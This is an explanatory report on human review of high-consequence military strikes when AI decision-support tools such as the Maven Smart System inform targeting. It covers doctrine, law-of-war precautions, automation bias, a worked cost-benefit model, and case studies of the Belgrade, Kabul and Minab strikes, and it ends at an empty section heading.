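# Human review of strategic and high-consequence strikes when AI informs the targeting

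## How strikes are planned, and what AI tools now do in the process

Before a military strike, intelligence analysts establish what a place or vehicle is, targeting specialists match it with a weapon, lawyers check the attack against the law of war, and a commander decides whether to approve it. Since 2017 the US armed forces have been adding artificial intelligence to this work, much of it as *AI decision-support systems*. This software analyses data and offers targets, rankings or courses of action to the people who decide, but does not itself release a weapon. It lets a small staff find and strike targets much faster than before. Officers, lawyers and researchers disagree about how closely people should still examine a strike when that speed is possible.

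The disagreement matters most for two groups of strikes. A *high-consequence strike* is one that could kill many civilians, widen a war or do other grave and irreversible harm, whether it succeeds or goes wrong. A *strategic strike* aims to affect the course of a war or a state's core capacities, and any use of nuclear weapons counts as one. An attack on a leadership bunker under a capital city would be both. An attack on a crowded building that analysts have mistaken for a barracks would be high-consequence but not strategic.

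US forces call their procedure the joint targeting cycle, where "joint" means that it covers all the services. The newest public account is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). A doctrine chart from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2025) lists the publication, but reading current joint publications online requires an official access card, so a later edition may exist that isn't public. *Beyond Targeting*, by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, still cites the 2018 text. NATO's equivalent publication is *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021).

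### The joint targeting cycle

The Joint Chiefs of Staff define a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a force is considering for attack or other action. It can be a facility, a person, a piece of equipment, an organisation or something virtual. The cycle from a commander's aims to a strike has six phases, and staffs may work on several at once.

The joint force commander, who leads all the services' forces in an operation, starts the targeting cycle by setting objectives and priorities. An older Joint Staff briefing, *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), reduces this phase to the question "What is our goal?" The commander also decides what forces may do to which kinds of target and who may approve targets on the commander's behalf. In the same phase, planners decide how they will measure success.

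Target development is the second stage, where most of the intelligence work happens. Analysts start with a whole system, such as an air defence network with its radars, missile sites, airfields and command links, and work out which parts the enemy can least do without. They then build a folder on each candidate. The folder provides material for the *target package*, the file that reviewers eventually see, which identifies the target and sets out the evidence for it, the proposed weapon and the expected harm.

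Each candidate may then face two checks. In *vetting*, the intelligence agencies examine whether the folder describes the target correctly. In *validation*, a board checks that striking it would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when a force may fire. In the Joint Staff briefing of 2009, the agencies vote and advise on each target. By 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff treated vetting as optional and advised commanders to save it for targets at high risk of mischaracterisation or with both military and civilian uses, because vetting everything would overstretch the agencies. The agencies' findings do not limit the commander's authority to strike.

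Validated targets go on a target list, with a separate list for those that carry restrictions. The *no-strike list* records protected places, such as schools and hospitals, that forces may not attack unless their protected status changes. The intelligence staff maintain this list, and its usefulness depends on how up to date they keep it.

In the third phase, specialists called weaponeers work out which weapon, and how many, would produce the effect the commander wants. Trained staff also carry out *collateral damage estimation*, a staged method for predicting harm to civilians and civilian objects. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that no one may decide to strike based on numbers alone. If the expected harm exceeds the theatre's limits, the case goes to the Secretary of Defense or the president through a procedure called sensitive target approval and review.

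The fourth phase is the commander's decision. Staff from the different services merge their nominations into one ranked draft list. A coordination board, normally led by a deputy or another senior officer, reviews the draft, and the commander then approves, rejects or changes it. Doctrine warns the board against becoming too involved in tactical detail. The commander whose consent a strike needs is its *approval authority*, but in routine planning the commander gives that consent to a list of targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that air planning involves hundreds of targets per cycle. A commander who approves that many relies heavily on the work of analysts, weaponeers and lawyers in the previous two phases.

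As planning proceeds, the staff judge advocate, the commander's legal adviser, reviews both the choice of targets and the assignment of forces for compliance with the law. This review is advice to the commander, who makes the decision.

In the fifth phase, units plan and carry out their missions. Because the situation may have changed since approval, staff must recheck that the target still matters and that they have located it accurately, and someone must positively identify it before the attack. The strike can still be called off at this point. In the sixth phase, analysts assess the physical damage, the weapons' performance and the harm to civilians, and recommend whether to attack again.

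### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

How much of this a target receives depends largely on time. *Deliberate targeting* is the planned process for targets known in advance, with time for staged checks before the attack. *Dynamic targeting* is the faster process for targets that forces find, or that change, too late for deliberate targeting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Targeting* (2007), a now superseded edition of the doctrine, introduced these terms to replace "planned" and "immediate". They describe when a target turned up, not how important it is.

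Deliberate air strikes run on a 72-hour timetable that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco trace to the Vietnam War. The first 12 hours go to turning the commander's guidance into directions for the air force. Target development takes the next 24. Matching weapons and aircraft to targets takes 30 hours and overlaps with target development, and writing the order that tells every crew what to fly takes six more. Even when everything works, the strike comes three or four days after the guidance.

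Dynamic targeting compresses the sequence into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Operators detect something, establish its identity and position, keep watching it, choose how to attack it, attack, and assess the result. Validation, the legal check and the damage estimate all take place in the "target" step. The Joint Chiefs of Staff hold these targets to the same general standards but accept that staff may know them in less detail before the attack. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can complete nearly all of these steps by itself, with a much shorter approval process.

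The two processes can also be combined. Planners may prepare an attack on a mobile missile launcher weeks ahead through the deliberate process, then wait for the launcher to appear and strike it through the dynamic one. In US usage, a *time-sensitive* target is so threatening or so fleeting that the commander will divert forces to hit it at once, while a *sensitive* target needs review by the president or the Secretary of Defense. A ballistic missile site with a high estimate of civilian harm can be both, which leaves the staff very little time to examine a strike that needs especially close review.

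Dynamic targeting can handle only a limited number of strikes because commanders keep only a few aircraft on alert for it. Neither it nor the 72-hour planning cycle copes well when a commander suddenly wants several dozen already planned targets struck within a day or two. *Beyond Targeting* is by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, one of whom watched this problem frustrate General Tommy Franks during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. They want AI to shorten the 72 hours, and they make a fair argument that much of that time adds no scrutiny. Staff spend it keeping spreadsheets and slides consistent across several headquarters, and mismatched versions can lead to the deaths of civilians or friendly troops. But the delay also gives new intelligence time to arrive and analysts with doubts time to speak up. A shorter cycle would lose those opportunities unless planners deliberately set aside time for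 checking.

### What Maven does along the way

The best-known American decision-support system is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-integration company Palantir took over as the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives the fullest public description and draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents. The system reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. By early 2026, every US combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations in a region or a field such as cyber) held licences for it.

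The software is least involved in the planning phase that sets the commander's goals. Such systems can alert a commander to unusual enemy behaviour and suggest responses, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco exclude the choice of objectives from their proposal for automating air planning.

In target development, the software fuses data and detects possible targets. Data fusion brings drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and documents onto a single map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. For detection, computer-vision models, which are trained to recognise objects in images, search the feeds and put a yellow box around each possible target on the user's screen. Analysts remain responsible for confirming or rejecting the labels. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, has said that his analysts used to spend 97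 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. If Maven does free those hours, a headquarters can choose whether to use them to examine each target more closely or to process more targets.

The system later gained large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Analysts can use them to query the data in ordinary language, look for patterns across thousands of detections, and request possible courses of action. So far the model used for this has been Anthropic's Claude. In 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic over limits on military use and told its contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, so another model may replace it. What users have learned about how Claude behaves may not apply to the new model.

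Weapon pairing happens in the third phase. Once a user selects a detected target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or guns that could hit it. The criteria CSIS names are time to strike, distance and fuel, which all concern delivering the weapon. The same interface shows information about the civilian population, but presumably the user has to take it into account when choosing.

Maven then sends the strike request up the chain of command and, once a person has approved it, passes the target data and firing order straight to the artillery units. Afterwards the user can watch the result on the same screen and store the damage assessment. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that staff previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. The software is still advisory in the sense that a person must consent before anything fires, but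 there are now very few steps between its advice and the firing order.

CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour. That may be right, but it offers measurements only of speed and staffing, not of how often the people using the system identified targets correctly.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The most quoted of those measurements is that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. It comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study of how the corps developed the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. According to the study, many regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in US military history.

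The comparison is between an exercise, in which units finished by firing live rounds at practice targets, and a war. Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors who had worked on the system, and observed one development exercise in June 2023. She was studying how the Army got the software built, and the comparison includes no error rate for either cell. It also concerns a cell for urgent targets, whose work is narrower than the full cycle with its vetting agencies and review boards.

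Later versions of the claim are less precise. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that 20 people in 2022 did targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003, and elsewhere in the same paper they apply the saving to "the targeting cycle". CSIS links the result to the exercises of 2023 and 2024. The claim is believable evidence that Maven removes a great deal of manual labour, but it cannot show that 20 people examine targets as well as 2,000 did.

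Probasco also reports that Army leaders hope to reach a thousand good decisions an hour, counting decisions both to choose and to dismiss targets. If 20 people divided these decisions evenly, with only one person considering each, they would have 72 seconds per decision.

The 2026 war with Iran showed a comparable tempo in combat. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and had settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. According to media reports, the targets struck on the first day included a school in a former military building. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well the system had performed.

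### Approval, review and misplaced trust

"Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote during that war. But an officer can make a final decision with little scrutiny, for example by reading a one-line summary, seeing that the software and two subordinates agree, and consenting within half a minute.

A *full deliberative review* requires more than a formal approval, which records that someone with the right rank consented. In the review, named people go back to the evidence and examine the law, the likely consequences of a strike, and other ways to reach the same end, including not striking. They have enough time to find a mistake and the authority to stop the strike. Most elements of this review already exist in the targeting cycle, but they are divided among analysts, weaponeers, lawyers and boards, and each office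 can assume that another has checked the weak point.

"Strategic and high-consequence strikes" is a descriptive label. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not use it in the chapters of their 2018 publication that set out the targeting cycle and staff duties. The nearest official procedure is sensitive target approval and review, which refers the gravest cases to the most senior decision-makers. The publication leaves the details of that procedure to a separate instruction. Deliberate targeting is a different category despite the similar name, since a target can go through the whole planned process and be approved as one entry among hundreds.

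Reviewers who work with a decision-support system can show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Psychologists call the first an error of commission. For example, the software labels a row of fuel lorries as missile launchers, and the analyst confirms the label although the picture shows lorries. The second is an error of omission, as when the software does not flag a clinic that opened last month, so nobody looks for it. Omissions are probably harder to catch with a tool like Maven, because its yellow boxes draw analysts' attention to what is inside them and nothing prompts a check of the rest of the image.

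*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is right. An officer who has seen the software mistake shadows for vehicles may then dismiss its correct warning that a target building is a school.

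## The case for full review, and when it is worth the delay

A full deliberative review takes time and occupies analysts and lawyers who could be examining other strikes. Its supporters offer several reasons to do it anyway, which vary in strength and don't all support the same kind of review.

### Irreversible harm

The most obvious reason for full review is that nobody can undo a strike. A headquarters that discovers its mistake an hour after impact can correct its database and compensate the families, but it cannot bring back the people it killed.

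Waiting can do permanent harm too. Suppose a drone crew sees soldiers fuelling a missile on a mobile launcher, and the missile hits a town during an hour-long review. Those deaths are as irreversible as deaths from a mistaken strike. The case for waiting therefore depends on whether the commander can still act later. An office block will normally still be there tomorrow, but the launcher may be gone in ten minutes. Irreversibility is a good reason to delay attacks on buildings, where one mistake can kill many civilians, but a much weaker reason to delay attacks on fleeting targets.

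### What the law asks of an attacker

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, requires some checking of targets. Its main text on targeting is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. However, Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers the protocol's rule on verifying targets to be probably also customary law, which binds states that have not joined the treaty.

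Under Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and has no special legal protection. They must choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, so someone must be able to stop it.

The rule of proportionality in Article 51 forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. An attack must satisfy this rule and also be directed at a military objective. An attack on a real barracks can be disproportionate because of the flats next door. A low casualty estimate also does not make a school a lawful target.

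The amount of checking Article 57 requires depends on the meaning of "feasible". The word is usually read as "practicable or practically possible", taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. Wolf treats a precaution as feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs the military burden, which includes delay, extra staff, lost targets and added risk to the attacker's own troops. Most rules in this field don't allow such weighing. For example, no state may argue that the ban on deliberately attacking civilian objects is too burdensome. A state that skips an unfeasible precaution must still distinguish military from civilian targets and respect proportionality.

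On this reading, the law requires more checking when more lives depend on it and when time allows, but it does not require a full review of every strike. It is therefore a stronger argument for fully reviewing the gravest planned strikes than for applying a uniform rule to all of them.

Wolf also argues that the duty covers every stage at which a civilian could end up as a target. Those stages are deciding which kinds of people or objects are lawful targets, choosing the method and features for recognising them, and identifying and locating the particular target. In his example, a staff carefully establishes that a factory is military, but the aircraft attack from so high that their crews cannot tell it from similar civilian factories. A reviewer who looks only at the file on the military factory would approve that attack.

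Armies that buy faster tools partly create the time pressure that complicates decisions about full review. In 2025, British forces tested a prototype targeting system, Project ASGARD, in Estonia and said it could cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an attacker cannot choose a method that leaves no time for checks and then cite the lack of time as an excuse.

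In easy cases, Human Rights Watch must be right that a force can't excuse its mistakes by pointing to haste it chose. A staff that sets itself a quota of 400 targets a day can't use the quota as an excuse when it hits a clinic. But a force may also choose to attack air defences quickly because its own crews would otherwise have to fly past them. Going slower would then lead to deaths that have to be counted in Wolf's comparison. Human Rights Watch doesn't explain how to separate the two kinds of pressure. It also goes beyond asking for better review and wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until safeguards are in place. A government could accept its point about self-made haste and still keep the software, provided it set aside time for the checks.

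### The reasonable commander and the machine's estimate

No formula determines when civilian harm becomes "excessive", so lawyers ask what a reasonable military commander would have decided. That commander is trained and competent, and acts in good faith on the information available at the time. The standard protects commanders from being judged in hindsight, so one who had good grounds to believe that a building was a barracks has not necessarily broken the law if it turns out to have been something else.

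So a great deal depends on what the commander knew and how they knew it. After a US strike hit an Iranian school in February 2026, Gary Corn, a former deputy legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and any AI output behind it (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, CNN). That question is hard to answer if the commander saw only a label and a confidence score. If ignorance were a defence, commanders would also have a reason to ask less. The duty to verify limits that incentive because it obliges them to look for information as well as judge what they already have.

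Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University and Marta Bo of the Asser Institute argue on legal grounds that decision-support systems deserve more suspicion than they get. States have spent years debating autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own, while treating advisory software as harmless because a person makes the decision. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) take the Israeli military's reported use of such systems since October 2023 as their case study. They argue that the software now identifies, selects and nominates targets, and that this could constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. The factual basis is contested. Much of what outsiders know about one of the systems, Lavender, comes from a magazine investigation, and Wolf notes that its accuracy is disputed.

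Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, explains how a commander's judgement might weaken. Her main example, which predates current AI tools, is the *non-combatant casualty cutoff value*, a number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike may go ahead without higher-level approval. The US and some allied forces have used these values, though the Pentagon had dropped them from its doctrine by 2018. They were meant to determine who approves a strike, but Dorsey worries that officers come to read them as the amount of harm that is acceptable. She thinks AI tools extend this habit because they present many estimates of civilian harm quickly and make them seem precise.

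One danger she describes is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first number one hears. If the software predicts four civilian deaths and the commander then learns that displaced families have moved in next door, the commander may raise the estimate only to six, when a fresh assessment would have given thirty. Another danger is that commanders who keep following recommendations lose skill, because they get little practice in making the judgement themselves.

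These mechanisms are plausible, but Dorsey doesn't measure how often they change a real decision. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, found no automation bias in an experiment on approving strikes. Dorsey also accepts that the tools can help protect civilians. Her argument is best read as advice on how to conduct a review. A person should use the evidence to work out the expected harm, and a reviewer who only confirms that the machine's figure is under the limit has not judged proportionality.

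### Answering for the decision

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the Geneva Conventions, holds that people must make the legal determinations in an attack. In the observations that open *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, the ICRC says that responsibility lies with individuals and their commanders, who cannot transfer it to a program. It also warns that how these AI systems work, and how people use them, may make it harder to hold anyone criminally responsible.

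A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility for lawful use "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". If so, someone is already accountable for each strike, and a longer review might seem to add nothing.

But a person can be liable for a decision without being able to explain it. An officer who approved a target because the system ranked it highly can give little reason beyond that ranking. The label "human error" can also put the blame on whoever acted last. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* objects that verification is a chain of collection, analysis and classification, so the last person may have inherited a fault from much earlier.

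A full review improves accountability if named people write down what they relied on and why. It can also weaken accountability, because when six people sign, each can blame the other five. Accountability alone requires a clear record and one person responsible for the decision, and a fairly short check could provide both.

### One fault, many targets

An analyst who misreads a photograph makes one mistake, but a wrong entry in a shared database can cause the same mistake wherever the software uses it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can do damage even without creating faulty intelligence, by carrying it into operations at a new speed and scale while leaving fewer opportunities to verify it. The ICRC also warns that an error in one machine-learning component can spread to every function that depends on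 it, and that testing may not have revealed this possibility.

The speed of attacks matters because armies learn from their mistakes after the strike. Suppose one outdated map layer has put ten wrong buildings on a target list. A force that attacks one building a week may discover the fault after the first or second strike, but if it attacks all ten on the first night, the damage assessment arrives too late to prevent the other mistaken strikes.

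People share bad data too. As Corn points out, humans, like AI, are only as good as the data they can draw on. A central database even has an advantage, because fixing one entry corrects every file that uses it. Part of the remedy is therefore to keep the data clean. But three reviewers who consult the same outdated map will agree with one another and with the AI's output. To find a shared error, at least one of them needs an independent source. If an entry proves wrong, that reviewer also needs to ask which other targets depend on it.

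### A wider war

Some mistakes do harm far beyond the target. A missile that kills a third country's officers can bring that country into the war, and in the extreme case a mistake could lead to nuclear escalation. The ICRC points out that shortening the time for decisions also matters at the strategic level, because whether a conflict escalates can depend on how people respond to a machine's analysis.

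Hesitation can also widen a war, for instance if it allows an attack that the victim's allies then feel bound to avenge. And a strike on a correctly identified target can still escalate a conflict. Checking photographs may help confirm which officers are in a bunker, but it won't predict how their government will react to their deaths. To guard against escalation, the review therefore has to include people who understand the other governments involved, and it has to treat not striking as a real choice. These experts' forecasts will be much less certain than an analyst's finding that a building is a school, so expectations of the review should be modest.

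### Restraint when every strike is lawful

The arguments so far concern strikes that go wrong or set off something worse. The Israeli legal scholars Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky have a different worry, which would remain even if every target were correct and every attack lawful.

The law of war never requires an army to strike every lawful target. Armies have generally left many alone, sometimes for moral or practical reasons and sometimes because they could not find and attack them all. Decision-support systems weaken that last limit. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that might identify 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that could generate 50 a day, matching the yearly total in two days. As armies become able to attack more of the targets the law allows, destruction can grow enormously without a single violation. Proportionality offers little protection because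 commanders apply it to one attack at a time.

A remark by General Michael Kurilla, who led US Central Command until 2025, supports the premise. Lyngaas reports that Kurilla said the ability to gather and analyse data had somewhat limited the pace of US operations in Afghanistan in the late 2000s and early 2010s. His command later built a system that could attack over a thousand targets a day.

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) oppose autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules better than people do, because they think a soldier's freedom to hold fire when firing would be lawful is worth protecting.

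One proposed remedy for decision-support systems is a stricter rule of proportionality. The law could presume that an AI-assisted strike is illegal once civilian harm passes a fixed threshold, or it could allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky admits that "high value" is hard to define and that the rule could encourage defenders to hide among civilians. Dorsey's objection to casualty numbers may also apply, because a threshold meant as a limit could become an allowance, as she fears the cutoff values did.

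Shereshevsky acknowledges that the argument is theoretical. Nobody has shown that armies fighting bitter urban wars would destroy much less without these systems, since they might strike as many targets as their staffs could find. The argument also only partly supports full review, because if reviewers see only the gravest strikes, the thousands of smaller lawful ones that most worry Shany and Shereshevsky go ahead as before. Review can restore some restraint over the strikes it covers, but only if reviewers may reject a lawful strike because it isn't worth doing.

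### What review costs

The most serious objection is that delay also harms people. While reviewers deliberate, a launcher may fire, or a unit under attack may lose soldiers the strike was meant to protect. Wolf describes a less obvious problem, which is that the same number of operators will get through fewer proposed targets if they spend longer on each. Raising the standard of proof to spare civilians also means missing more genuine targets.

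Human review also fails. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes the usual practice for targets selected in advance, in which military lawyers scrutinise the list and human reviewers recheck the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack. The school in Minab was still hit. An extra layer of reviewers is worth having only if they find errors that the earlier layers missed.

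Software might find some of those errors. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) reports that proponents expect AI to make operations more accurate and improve compliance with the law. The ICRC accepts that well-designed tools can help commanders meet their duty to assess information from all available sources. A program that compares this week's satellite image with last year's and reports a new playground would do more for civilians than a tired officer with a checklist. This is a good argument for giving reviewers such tools, but not for dropping the review, because somebody still has to decide what the playground means for the strike.

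Officials answer that people already make the decisions. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate. Like Admiral Cooper's assurance, this doesn't establish how much those people examine. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but leaves open what is appropriate. Legal experts told Lyngaas that AI's speed is raising new questions about when and how often a person needs to be involved.

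### A worked example

A simple calculation can show how these considerations trade off against each other. The numbers below are invented, and the values are in arbitrary points.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the target is wrong | 0.02 |
| d | Chance that review finds the mistake | 0.6 |
| L | Loss from striking a wrong target | 1,000 |
| D | Cost of the delay | 3 |
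| f | Chance that review rejects a sound target | 0.05 |
| V | Value of striking a sound target | 50 |

Without a review, the headquarters strikes every target and suffers the loss L whenever one is wrong. A review prevents that loss when the target is wrong and the reviewers notice, so on average it saves p × d × L. It costs D every time. It also costs the value of sound targets that reviewers reject by mistake, which averages f × (1 − p) × V. The review pays when

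p × d × L > D + f × (1 − p) × V.

With the values in the table, the left side is 0.02 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 12, and the right side is 3 + 0.05 × 0.98 × 50 = 5.45. The expected benefit of the review is more than twice the expected loss from it, even though 98 of every 100 targets are sound.

If the loss from a mistake is 100, as it might be for an isolated shed, the left side falls to 1.2 and the right side stays at 5.45, so the review isn't worthwhile. Even an instantaneous review wouldn't be, because the loss from rejecting sound targets is 2.45 on its own. With the other values unchanged, the review breaks even when the loss from a mistake is about 454. This is the basic case for reserving full review for the gravest strikes.

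The quality of the review matters as much as the stakes. If reviewers facing the loss of 1,000 find only a quarter of the mistakes and take just as long, the review saves 5 points but loses 5.45, which makes it worse than no review.

Review can be harder to justify for very valuable targets. If V rises from 50 to 500, the right side becomes 27.5 and exceeds the 12 points saved. An enemy headquarters in a city may have both a high V and a high L, so a target's importance does not by itself justify review. The case for review is stronger when reviewers seldom reject sound targets. For a fixed site, the loss from a wrong rejection is often smaller than V, because the staff can gather better evidence and propose the target again.

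### What the sum leaves out

The first difficulty is estimating the inputs. A headquarters rarely knows p for a given kind of target, and it cannot learn d from the mistakes that reviewers found, because that count leaves out the ones they missed. For a strike that could widen a war, L is a guess about something that may never have happened before, so an officer can set it low to justify skipping the review or very high to block the strike.

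The calculation also treats each target separately. Suppose a fault in the database affects five targets, each with a loss of 100, and the staff would otherwise strike them all without review. If reviewing one target leads the staff to withdraw all five, the review saves 0.02 × 0.6 × 500 = 6 points. That is just enough to justify a review that would not be justified for a single target.

Delay can also be useful. The ICRC notes that militaries recognise "tactical patience", or slowing the tempo, as a way to reduce civilian casualties. An extra day of watching a building may show that children arrive in the morning, which is evidence the review needs. Besides accepting or rejecting a strike, reviewers can propose a smaller weapon or a night attack, which keeps most of V and removes much of L.

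Shany and Shereshevsky would object to the formula's term for rejected targets, which counts every sound target that reviewers turn down as a loss. If reviewers reject a lawful strike because its military advantage is too slight for the destruction it would cause, the formula counts an error where Shany and Shereshevsky would see restraint.

Putting civilian deaths and military gains on one scale also hides who bears the losses. Civilians near the target bear most of L, while the attacker's own troops may bear much of D, and the attacker decides how to weigh one against the other. This turns a judgement into arithmetic, a habit Dorsey warns about, and is a reason to use the sum to allocate reviewers' time but never to approve a strike. A staff that cannot tell whether a building is a barracks or a clinic may not justify attacking it by arguing that checking does more harm than good on average.

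## Three strikes that review did not stop

A review is worth doing only if the reviewers find mistakes. Before each of the three American strikes described here, trained people examined and approved the target, although evidence of the mistake was already in a government file, on a live video feed or on the open internet. No public account blames AI for the strikes in Belgrade and Kabul, so they are a useful comparison for the strike on the school in Minab, where investigators think AI played a part.

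### Belgrade, 7 May 1999

During NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The bombs landed where the crew aimed them. The CIA had proposed the building as a target because it thought it was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav agency that dealt in arms. The real headquarters stood about 300 metres away.

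George Tenet, then the CIA's director, explained the mistake to the House intelligence committee that July. The agency had the directorate's street address but not its coordinates. An intelligence officer estimated the position from the numbering on neighbouring streets, a technique soldiers learn for finding approximate locations, and picked the wrong building. None of the officer's three maps marked the directorate or showed the embassy in its current place.

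Staff then searched several databases for embassies, hospitals and other protected sites near the coordinates, and found no embassy. China had moved its embassy there in 1996 and American officials had visited the new building, but nobody had entered the new address in the targeting databases. Satellite images showed no flag or seal that would have identified the building as an embassy.

The officers who reviewed the package at higher headquarters saw a legitimate kind of target with exact coordinates and took the location as settled. If they had asked how the CIA obtained the coordinates, they would probably have learned that the method was unfit for aiming a bomb. A call to a diplomat who knew the city might also have exposed the error. One intelligence officer suspected that the directorate was somewhere else and told working-level colleagues, but no one who heard of the doubt stopped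 the mission.

This was a deliberate strike, and about three weeks passed between the preparation of the file and the attack, so lack of time explains very little. The database search may even have given false reassurance, because it looked like an independent check of the target but could only show whether a protected site that staff already knew about stood nearby. Tenet's explanation is the CIA's account of its own mistake, and the Chinese government rejected it.

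### Kabul, 29 August 2021

The Kabul strike came in the last days of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan. Three days earlier a suicide bomber at the airport had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans, and commanders expected another attack at any moment. They had intelligence that the attackers might use a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. Drone operators followed one for about eight hours and watched its driver make several stops and load containers. They thought the containers held explosives, but reporters later concluded that they held water. When the driver parked in a courtyard, the force fired a missile. It killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine of his relatives, seven of them children.

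The Pentagon at first defended the strike, but admitted the mistake on 17 September. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the case and presented his findings in November. He found no violation of the law of war and blamed errors in execution, poor communication and *confirmation bias*, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. The video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought an observer could easily miss the child in real time.

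The people who approved the strike had eight hours, which is a long time for a dynamic target, but they spent it gathering more video of the same behaviour and had only one explanation for it. An aid worker might load containers into a car just as a bomber would. Somebody could have looked up the buildings Ahmadi visited, one of which was his employer's office. The last chance to catch the mistake came when a child appeared on the video.

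The commanders' fear was reasonable, and a real bomb at the airport might have killed many more people than the strike did. They couldn't wait for certainty, but they could have asked one person in the room to argue that the driver was harmless, which would have taken almost no time.

After the Kabul strike, the Biden administration built up a Pentagon staff to prevent civilian harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Most of that staff was gone by the time of the Minab strike.

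### Minab, 28 February 2026

On the first day of the US war with Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, and that no other American targeting error this century has caused as many child casualties. Iranian state media gave a toll of 168 children and 14 adults, according to *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (Cohen, CNN). Human Rights Watch (2026) reviewed lists of the dead and matched some of the names to those on body bags and caskets.

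The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces, on land that had once belonged to the base. The Washington Post found that the school itself was on an American target list, according to Newser's *Iranian School Appeared on US List of Targets* (2026). The missiles hit the school because of this mistake in the list, not because they strayed from the base, so a more accurate weapon would have made no difference.

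Anyone could have found evidence that the building was a school. In satellite images from 2013, it shared a compound with the base. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. LiFO's *CNN για πλήγμα στο σχολείο στο Ιράν* (2026), a Greek summary of CNN's reporting, adds that images from December 2025 showed dozens of people playing in the yard. The school also had a website and was active on social media, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Military Times.

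Semafor partly defends the reviewers, arguing that they would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new images with old ones. That holds for the fence, which might have been an internal security barrier, but it is less convincing for the play markings, which should have led reviewers to question the target even from a single image.

The evidence of American responsibility is also largely public. The law and policy journal Just Security cites missile fragments consistent with a Tomahawk. It also cites a video of a Tomahawk hitting the base next door that day, which the investigative group Bellingcat geolocated. The United States is the only country in the war known to operate that missile. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he wasn't certain who was responsible, according to the broadcaster KTNV. In July he told Fox News that it might never be possible to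 say what happened.

### What officials have said anonymously about Minab

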